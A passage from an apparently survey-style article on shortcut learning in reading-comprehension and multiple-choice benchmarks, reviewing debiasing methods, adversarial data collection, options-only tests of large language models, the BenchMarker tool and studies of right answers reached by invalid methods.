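and weights each example by the smallest value of F × β among the four. On SQuAD, the model that sees only the most similar sentence scored 51.9%. Taking the ordinary model's validation score of 79.24% as the teacher's, F is about 0.35. If the sentence model gives "Clara Voss" a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.31. If that is the smallest of the four, 0.31 becomes the weight. The team then either softens the teacher's target by that weight or multiplies the example's training loss by 1 − 0.31.

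Because the method takes the smallest value, one wrong answer from any of the four models leaves the example unchanged. It therefore affects only about 3.4% of training examples in SQuAD, compared with 23.2% in Natural Questions. The scaling factor also makes the correction weakest for the shortcut that works most often, the one training rewards most. Wu and colleagues accept this because weakening every biased example would discard too much of the training data.

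### Higher scores without lower reliance

Mikula and colleagues tested resampling, LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation on BERT-base, which had the highest average reliance of the models they had fine-tuned on SQuAD. They targeted six features, one at a time. For each feature, they trained a shortcut model, a BERT without pre-training, on only the easier group of questions. These models answered 18% to 59% of the easier questions correctly and 4% to 19% of the harder ones.

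Only resampling consistently lowered reliance on the targeted feature. LearnedMixin lowered it most on average, but less consistently, and it often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too. Part of that drop in reliance may therefore come from lower accuracy on the easier questions.

The table gives the change in F1 on three other datasets, averaged over the six targeted features.

| Method | AdversarialQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
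|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.45 |
| LearnedMixin | −0.2 | −13.9 | −1.9 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.2 | +5.9 | +1.3 | +2.33 |

Confidence regularisation does better than resampling in the last column, but resampling was the method that consistently reduced reliance on shortcuts. Most of the differences come from Natural Questions, where Štefánik and colleagues found almost no relation between models' scores and how much they relied on shortcuts.

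The clearest case of F1 rising without a drop in reliance on the shortcut is confidence regularisation aimed at question-word distance. F1 on Natural Questions rose from 67.8 to 75.3, while reliance on distance rose by 1.1 points. When the team aimed the method at shared words, average F1 on the three datasets rose by 1.5 points and reliance on shared words rose by 0.9. Each model was trained only once, so increases in reliance of about a point could be chance, and these results don't establish that the method made the model more dependent on the shortcuts. They also give no sign that F1 rose because the model stopped using them.

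The team measured reliance on distance with SQuAD's questions but measured the gain on Natural Questions. A model could in principle rely less on distance in SQuAD but not in Natural Questions. Splitting the Natural Questions test by distance would show whether reliance fell there too.

The gain probably has little to do with the targeted feature, since F1 on Natural Questions rose by 3.9 to 7.5 points whichever of the six features the team chose. Learning from a teacher's probabilities may help by itself, because the probabilities carry more information than a single right answer. The longer training may also have helped, as it took 20,000 to 30,000 steps instead of about 10,000. A useful control would be to train a student with the same teacher and the same number of steps, but with the β values shuffled among the examples. If that student improved as much, the gain would not depend on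 knowing which examples the shortcut solves.

This control is more important because the paper's appendix gives the largest value of β for confidence regularisation as 0.1 in one passage and 0.9 in another. By the formula above, a β of 0.1 would lower the teacher's 0.90 only to 0.87, which is close to plain distillation, while a β of 0.9 would lower it to 0.40.

LearnedMixin may also be better than these results suggest, because Mikula and colleagues tuned both methods on question-word distance and kept the same settings for the other features. LearnedMixin lost 6.4 points on Natural Questions when aimed at distance, but 21.4 when aimed at shared words. Its best penalty strength was 0.4 in their work, compared with 2.0 in Clark and colleagues' work. Mikula and colleagues also used AdversarialQA scores to choose some settings, so that dataset was not a fully independent test.

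Debiasing can also shift a model's reliance to other features. For each debiasing method, Mikula and colleagues took the case where it most reduced reliance on the targeted feature, then measured reliance on the other features. Prediction bias for those other features rose by an average of 0.31 after confidence regularisation, 0.38 after resampling and 0.6 after LearnedMixin. These increases are too small to rank the methods, given that each method was run only once. They are a reason to measure every known feature after debiasing, since a small average increase can include a large increase for one feature.

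### Gains on six unseen datasets

Wu and colleagues tested their method on six datasets not used in training. The table shows the changes in exact match for BERT-base with the version of the method that softens the teacher's targets.

| Training dataset | Training questions that all four restricted models solve (%) | Change on the same dataset | Average change on six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
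| Natural Questions | 23.2 | +1.29 | +2.36 |
| HotpotQA | 6.9 | +0.99 | +0.40 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2 | +0.85 | +0.82 |
| SQuAD | 3.4 | +0.15 | +0.76 |
| NewsQA | 1.0 | +0.14 | −0.10 |

The gain is largest for the dataset with the most biased examples and absent for the one with the fewest, as we would expect if the method were removing shortcuts. Results on the unseen datasets also give some support for this explanation. After training on Natural Questions, exact match rose by 3.93 points on questions about film plots but only 0.27 on RelationExtraction, where the restricted models do best. A model that stops using a shortcut should gain least where the shortcut works. But RelationExtraction also had by far the highest score before debiasing, which left less room for improvement.

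Distillation is again another possible explanation for the improvement. In the version that weights the loss, the model trained on Natural Questions gained 1.72 points on the unseen datasets. When the team replaced the teacher's probabilities with the single right answers, the score fell by 1.95 points, to slightly below the ordinary model's. By F1, the same change removed 1.34 of a 1.96-point gain. The team didn't test distillation without the bias weights, so the results don't separate the two effects.

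Even with that control, an average gain could not show that a bias had gone. Suppose a shortcut works on 60% of a dataset's questions and the overall score rises by 2.36 points. Any of these changes would produce the rise:

| Change where the shortcut works | Change where it fails | Change in the gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| +2.36 | +2.36 | None |
| 0 | +5.90 | 5.90 points smaller |
| +3.93 | 0 | 3.93 points larger |

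Wu and colleagues had already run their restricted models on all six unseen datasets, so they could have reported the debiased model's score separately for the questions each restricted model solved and the questions it did not, without collecting new data.

### How many anti-shortcut examples a model needs

Changing the training data avoids the need for a shortcut model. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT-base on sets of 5,000 questions from SQuAD or 4,000 from the multiple-choice dataset RACE, varying the share of questions where the shortcut fails (anti-shortcut examples) from 0% to 100%. They looked for the share at which the model scored as well on these questions as on those where the shortcut works.

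| Shortcut | Dataset | Share of anti-shortcut examples for equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the first sentence | SQuAD | 70% |
| The right option contains the word most associated with correct options | RACE | 80% |
| The right option shares the most words with the passage and question | RACE | 90% |
| The answer is in the sentence that best matches the question's words | SQuAD | Scores unequal at almost every share |
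| The answer is the only name or date of its type | SQuAD | Scores unequal at almost every share |

Models needed the fewest anti-shortcut examples to avoid the shortcuts that were easiest to learn. This may be because a model that learns a rule quickly also quickly learns that the rule often fails.

Every share in the table is well above half. In a five-sentence passage, the first sentence would contain the answer a fifth of the time by chance, so the position rule is uninformative only when it fails on about 80% of questions. When it fails on half, the first sentence is still by far the best guess. Resampling stops at an even split, which may be one reason it lowers reliance on the shortcut without necessarily removing it. The 70% figure also fits the earlier finding that models trained on ordinary SQuAD, where the position rule fails on about two-thirds of questions, show no measurable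 reliance on position.

Once the model scored equally well with and without the shortcut, adding more anti-shortcut examples made it worse at questions where the shortcut works. For word matching and type matching, Shinoda and colleagues conclude that changing the mix of training examples is not enough, and suggest methods like Clark and colleagues'. But some of the remaining gap may come from natural differences in difficulty, since the experiment has no human scores to rule this out.

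### Questions written to defeat a model

Another way to get examples that counter a shortcut is to have people write questions that a model gets wrong, as Bartolo and colleagues did for AdversarialQA. In Mikula and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on that dataset relied less on SQuAD's shortcuts. But AdversarialQA also differs from the other training sets in its writers, instructions and passages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing questions to fool a model.

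*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed most of those differences by randomly assigning writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large, and the third wrote questions without a model. All three wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Every writer earned $0.75 for five questions, and those in the adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

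The team built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If k of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those k questions in the first set, k randomly chosen questions by the same group of writers in the second, and k questions by the writers who worked without a model in the third. The table gives exact-match scores for RoBERTa-large, averaged over ten training runs.

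| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same writers | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
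| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but usually worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on nine of twelve ordinary datasets when trained on standard questions instead, by more than 10 points on six of them. Mixing adversarial questions with other training data did not always help. RoBERTa scored 47.5 on TriviaQA after training on 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions. Adding the questions that had fooled BERT lowered its score to 38.8, while adding standard questions raised it slightly, to 48.0.

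Part of the reason may be that writers changed what they asked about. In test sets of equal size, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the standard ones. In samples of 100 from each group, 11 of the questions that fooled BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the random ones from the same writers and 7 of the standard ones. This could explain the gain on DROP, which requires arithmetic. Random questions from the adversarial writers usually gave better results than only those that fooled BERT, perhaps because the random sets kept more ordinary questions.

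The study gives strong reason not to expect training on adversarial questions to raise scores on other datasets. It is much weaker evidence about shortcuts, because Kaushik and colleagues did not measure how much the models relied on them. The standard-trained models may have scored higher partly because they used shortcuts that also work on the test datasets, so training on AdversarialQA may reduce both reliance on shortcuts and scores on other datasets. The team published its data, so other researchers could retrain the models and measure their reliance with the existing SQuAD splits.

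### Recent methods

Newer work still doesn't combine the two kinds of evidence. During training, *DBR* (2025) masks words that act as shortcuts and aligns the model's output distributions, so that the model's predictions depend less on those words. It addresses language-understanding tasks in which particular words correlate with particular labels, so its approach would need adapting to extractive questions.

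Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcuts in the updates that training examples make to a model. Their method, SART, gives an example less weight if its update points in a different direction from one that would improve results on a separate validation set, or if its update comes mostly from the final answer rather than the reasoning before it. A second step removes part of the update from such examples.

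SART was tested on three artificial tasks in which a shortcut worked for 70% of the training examples. In one, the task was to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. On examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy across the tasks was 87.9% with SART and 19.4% with ordinary training.

Testing on examples that contradict the shortcut is the right check, and the difference is large. But the model had only 3.2 million parameters, and each task had 2,000 training examples. The validation set also followed the true rule throughout, which gave SART guidance that ordinary training lacked. Real datasets rarely come with examples known to be free of shortcuts. The experiments included no question-answering dataset and no second real dataset, so they can't show whether relying less on a shortcut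 would raise out-of-distribution scores.

### What to check after debiasing

The first check on a debiasing method is whether it reduces the model's reliance on the targeted feature, measured over several training runs with the same questions and threshold before and after debiasing. Confidence regularisation aimed at question-word distance fails this check, regardless of its score on Natural Questions.

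If a model relies less on one shortcut after training, researchers should next measure its reliance on the other known shortcuts. A model that stops choosing the nearest name may start choosing the only name of the right type, and a test that only measures reliance on distance would miss the change.

The score on the harder group comes third. It is included because the gap between the groups can shrink even if the model only gets worse at the easier questions, as may have happened with LearnedMixin.

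The out-of-distribution (OOD) score comes last, as an estimate of accuracy on similar text. A fair comparison uses a model with the same teacher and the same amount of training but no information about the shortcut. Researchers should also split the second dataset by the targeted feature, because a gain only on questions where the shortcut works is not evidence that debiasing succeeded.

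## Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests and large language models

The checks described so far mostly start from a known training dataset, such as SQuAD. But large language models such as GPT-5 learn from huge collections of text that their developers don't fully disclose. That text may include the benchmark itself, so a right answer can come from memory. Developers also report scores on many benchmarks, and a weakness common to all the benchmarks could raise every score.

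Some of the earlier checks require control over the training data. Outside researchers can't retrain GPT-5 on one dataset at a time to see which shortcuts it learns from each, and it is hard to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests without knowing what the model was trained on. Other checks need at most the test questions and the model's answers. Mikula and colleagues tested T0 and Flan-T5 without training them, and the z-statistic for words in answer options can be computed without a model. Researchers can also edit the test questions, and a newly edited question can't have been in the training data.

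Partial-input tests also work on large language models, but their scores should be interpreted differently. Kaushik and Lipton trained each model on partial inputs from the dataset they were testing, so its score reflected patterns in that dataset. A large language model usually gets no such training, so if it succeeds with part of the input, it may be using general knowledge.

### Answering without the question

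In an options-only test, researchers give the model the answer options without the question and check whether it beats chance. For questions about images, the equivalent is to give the model the text without the image.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran this test on twelve models. They drew 1,000 questions each from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects at college level) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without first reasoning in writing.

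All twelve models scored above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is 25%. The table gives options-only scores, in per cent, for six other models, with chance at 25% in every column.

| Model | ARC | ARC with reasoning | MMLU | MMLU with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
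| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

Chance would typically move a guesser's score on 1,000 questions by about 1.4 points, so even the lowest score in the table is about ten times that far above 25%. Still, some of the right answers are lucky. If a model can work out a share k of the answers and guesses among m options on the rest, then

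score = k + (1 − k)/m

Solving for k gives 0.41 for GPT-5 on ARC and 0.18 for Command R on MMLU without reasoning. By this estimate, GPT-5 could work out about two-fifths of the ARC answers without seeing the questions.

The weakness recurs across benchmarks, largely in the same models. Without reasoning, 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the table rank in the same order on ARC and MMLU. One pair is tied on ARC, and one is reversed. This could mean that both benchmarks contain similar cues, or that more capable models are better at working out answers from little information, just as large models tended to do best on TriviaQA whatever shortcuts it contained.

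A 2024 study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger had already found options-only success in four open-weight models, and Balepur and colleagues report that newer models score higher. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered the scores by only a few points. For example, GPT-5 Mini with reasoning fell from 52.9% to 48.5% on ARC.

Reasoning significantly raised the score in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model saw the question (the paper's introduction gives 27), but in just 15 of 36 when it saw only the answer options. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's options-only score only slightly.

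When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA immediately, they scored about the same with and without the question. Most of their score with the question may therefore have come from the options. When they reasoned first, seeing the question made a clear difference.

### Guessing the missing question

When a model answers correctly from the options alone, researchers often take this as evidence of superficial cues. The main objection is that the model may have worked out what the question was and then answered it. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker* with the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that picks the soda can because it is the only drink is using a shortcut. It would not be using one if it reasoned that the other three don't belong in a recycling bin, inferred that the question is about recycling,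 and picked the soda can on that basis.

To find out which route models take, the 2025 team read 180 pieces of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B had written while answering ARC without the questions. They found five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- ruling out options that are false
- noticing what the options have in common
- guessing the missing question
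- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number

In a regression on ARC results, reasoning that used a superficial cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer as reasoning that did not. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

On ARC, the guessed questions matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it didn't. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

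This doesn't establish that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, then invent a question to which "soda can" is the answer. That question has a fair chance of resembling the real one, while a question invented to fit the motor oil is less likely to. Right answers would therefore tend to accompany better guesses at the question even if the guesses played no part in choosing the option.

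The written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in three ways. Models mostly kept the same answer when asked to reason, and GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time. When the team altered the options in 42 questions, the models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. The team treats the reasoning as "soft evidence".

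Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, trained a small Qwen model on maths problems in which each question's number was also its answer. The model learned to use the number and did badly when it was missing or misleading. The team counted reasoning as a shortcut if the answer was right with the cue and wrong without it. When GPT-4o read the reasoning to find these cases, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.62. A method that measured how early the model became sure of its answer scored 0.90. The researchers planted this cue, so the result doesn't show how common such cues are in real benchmarks, but it does show that a model's reasoning can look plausible when it relies on one.

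Changing the options is a more direct test. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model switched to the glass bottle. This is the same idea as a contrast set. It gives good evidence about one question, but Balepur and colleagues did not apply it to a whole benchmark.

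This doesn't prove that a model uses the cue when it has the question. The team also read reasoning from the normal test and found some superficial cues, but the model usually used them to check its answer after solving the problem.

### How BenchMarker separates the two cases

BenchMarker, a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, applies the objection to every question:

1. Give GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the options without the question. Each picks an answer and then guesses what the question was.
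2. Ask another model to compare the guess with the real question. The two match if someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.
3. Flag the question as having a shortcut if the answer is right but the guess doesn't match, and decide by majority vote among the three models.

Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks. They also searched the web for each question, because a question that is online may be in a model's training data.

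| Benchmark | Subject | Right from the options alone (%) | Flagged as a shortcut (%) | Found online (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 88 | 20 | 5 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 84 | 14 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 83 | 6 | 47 |
| ARC | School science | 55 | 6 | 38 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 52 | 23 | 0 |
| OpenBookQA | School science | 51 | 21 | 4 |
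| MMLU | 57 college subjects | 49 | 9 | 45 |
| SAT | School maths | 38 | 21 | 24 |
| SuperGPQA | 285 graduate subjects | 27 | 10 | 6 |
| AQuA | Algebra | 22 | 20 | 17 |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| QASC | School science, combining facts | 13 | 4 | 6 |

The models answered 49% of all the questions correctly from the options alone, but BenchMarker flagged only 12% as containing shortcuts. The two measures also rank the benchmarks differently. TruthfulQA has one of the highest options-only rates and one of the lowest shortcut rates, so a researcher who looked only at options-only rates would probably choose the wrong benchmarks to repair.

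Small differences between the shortcut rates mean little. GPT-5, which does the comparing in step 2, agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 questions. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed on 64%. Two people who labelled the same questions agreed with each other on 84%.

Some flags probably result from lucky guesses. If a model picks the right option at random and then makes up an unrelated question, BenchMarker counts a shortcut. AQuA's questions have five options, so a single random guess is right 20% of the time, which is close to both of AQuA's rates. Majority voting would lower the chance of a lucky success to about 10% if the three models guessed independently, but similar models tend to make similar guesses. Researchers could estimate the effect of luck by shuffling the options between questions and running the tool again.

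The check can also miss shortcuts. A model that has partly memorised a question might reproduce it on seeing the options, and BenchMarker would count that as inference. The check removed the largest shares of options-only successes from ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The first three have the most questions online, but none of HellaSwag's questions turned up there, so memorisation can't fully explain the large shares. Comparing online and offline questions within each benchmark would help test its role, and BenchMarker already records both labels.

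### Whether the flagged questions raise scores

A shortcut inflates a model's score only if the model still uses it when given the whole question. Balepur and colleagues gave ten models the full questions and compared their accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions. This comparison is similar to the one behind prediction bias.

Pooled across the twelve benchmarks, the models' accuracy was 77% on both flagged and unflagged questions. On eleven of the benchmarks, they did no better on the flagged questions. On TruthfulQA, they scored 60% on flagged questions and 78% on the rest. The exception was SuperGPQA, where they scored 53% on flagged questions and 47% on the rest. It is also the benchmark where some models in the 2025 study did about as well without seeing the question, so it is the most likely of the twelve to reward superficial cues in ordinary use.

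The comparison can't rule out that models rely on shortcuts in the other benchmarks. BenchMarker flags only questions that the models failed to infer, and those may be harder or worse written, so a model could gain from a cue and still score lower on them. If many flags come from lucky guesses, flagged and unflagged questions may barely differ.

Removing the flagged questions didn't change the ranking of the ten models, and neither did removing the same number of random questions. Scores ranged from 53% to 88%, so removing about an eighth of the questions was unlikely to reorder most of the models. This comparison would be more informative with models of similar ability.

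Making a benchmark harder doesn't necessarily remove its shortcuts. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. The ten models averaged 79% accuracy on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but the shortcut rate was 12% on both. (These shortcut rates match those for GPT-5 alone; the majority vote gives 9% for MMLU.) Part of the drop in accuracy came from faulty questions. BenchMarker found more than one correct option in 22% of MMLU-Pro's questions and 10% of MMLU's.

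### Right answers reached by invalid methods

Even when a question has no answer options, a model may reach the answer without the reasoning the question was meant to test. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics, physics and chemistry in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call a method invalid if it replaces an essential step with guessing, searching or an unsupported claim, and the rest of the solution doesn't establish the answer independently.

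One chemistry problem was to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fitted, and stopped without checking other salts. Testing candidates would have been valid if the model had first worked out what the data allowed and then ruled out the alternatives.

The team used three language models as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. A method counted as invalid only if two of them said it was. No model judged its own work.

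| Problems | Solutions judged invalid (%) |
|---|---|
| Common textbook problems | 2.2 |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4 |

These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't mean that 37.4% of the right answers on Humanity's Last Exam came from invalid methods. Part of the rise comes from including weaker models on the harder sets. With only the strongest version from each model family, the shares were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

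The share of right answers reached by invalid methods varied widely between models. The figures below combine the Olympiad-level problems and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Share of right answers judged invalid (%) | Right and not judged invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
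| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.5 had the most right answers of the eleven models tested but dropped to third when invalid ones were excluded. Gemini's low share is partly due to the voting rule. Gemini was one of the judges, so only two others could vote on its solutions, and both had to agree. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 needed only two votes out of three.

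Ren and colleagues compared the judges with experts on 300 solutions and found 75% agreement. The judges caught 61% of the solutions that experts considered invalid and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid ones. These error rates don't support the team's conclusion that all its published shares are lower bounds. If 10% of a model's solutions were invalid, the judges would flag about 21% at these rates, and they would overcount whenever the true share was below roughly 30%. The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary solutions, because the sample deliberately included many suspicious ones, but the low published shares could still be too high.

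Experts can also disagree about what counts as invalid. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested primes near it, and found six that worked. The team calls this invalid because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it with number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes proves that the answer is right. The team's own rule allows testing candidates when the check is conclusive, so the solution seems valid.

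An invalid method is different from a shortcut based on a spurious feature. The nearest-name rule depends on how people wrote the passages, but testing nearby primes would work on the same kind of problem in any benchmark. Partial-input tests and word counts can't detect this method because the model uses the whole question. A score that includes answers found this way may still overstate how well the model would do on problems whose answers are hard to guess or check.

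The team tested this by telling three of the models not to use such methods and letting them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, the share of solutions judged invalid fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Correct answers whose solutions weren't judged invalid fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly replaced invalid solutions with refusals, which suggests that they couldn't solve those problems properly. But the instruction also discouraged some valid work. In physics, correct answers with valid solutions fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

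### Sharing across benchmarks in recent models

Researchers have directly measured how well models from 2025 answer questions on many benchmarks when shown only the answer options. In one study, twelve models succeeded this way on three benchmarks. BenchMarker reported such success on twelve benchmarks, though at very different rates. Neither study measured whether the benchmarks share a particular cue. For example, choosing the option least like the others might explain success on most of the flagged questions in SocialIQA but on few of those in PIQA. To test this, researchers could define the rule, count how often it picks the correct answer on each benchmark, and compare models' scores on full questions where it works and where it fails.

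Ren and colleagues also compared several benchmarks using models from 2025 and 2026. The share of invalid solutions ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a physics test, to 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. Difficulty doesn't explain the order, since PHYBench is among the hardest of their tests. The team suggests that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, but presents this as a pattern rather than a demonstrated cause. If the suggestion is right, benchmarks with short answers may share a weakness even when their questions are otherwise unrelated.

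For extractive question answering, applying the earlier findings to recent models is an inference. The earlier models most similar to recent ones, T0 and Flan-T5, date from 2022 or earlier, and their results differed too much to suggest a trend.

The SQuAD splits could be used to test any model that can answer from a prompt. Because SQuAD has been public since 2016, a recent model may have memorized some of the answers, which could hide a gap between the groups. Researchers could reduce that risk by writing new passages about invented people and places. Each passage would have one version in which the name nearest the question's words is the right answer and another in which it is wrong.
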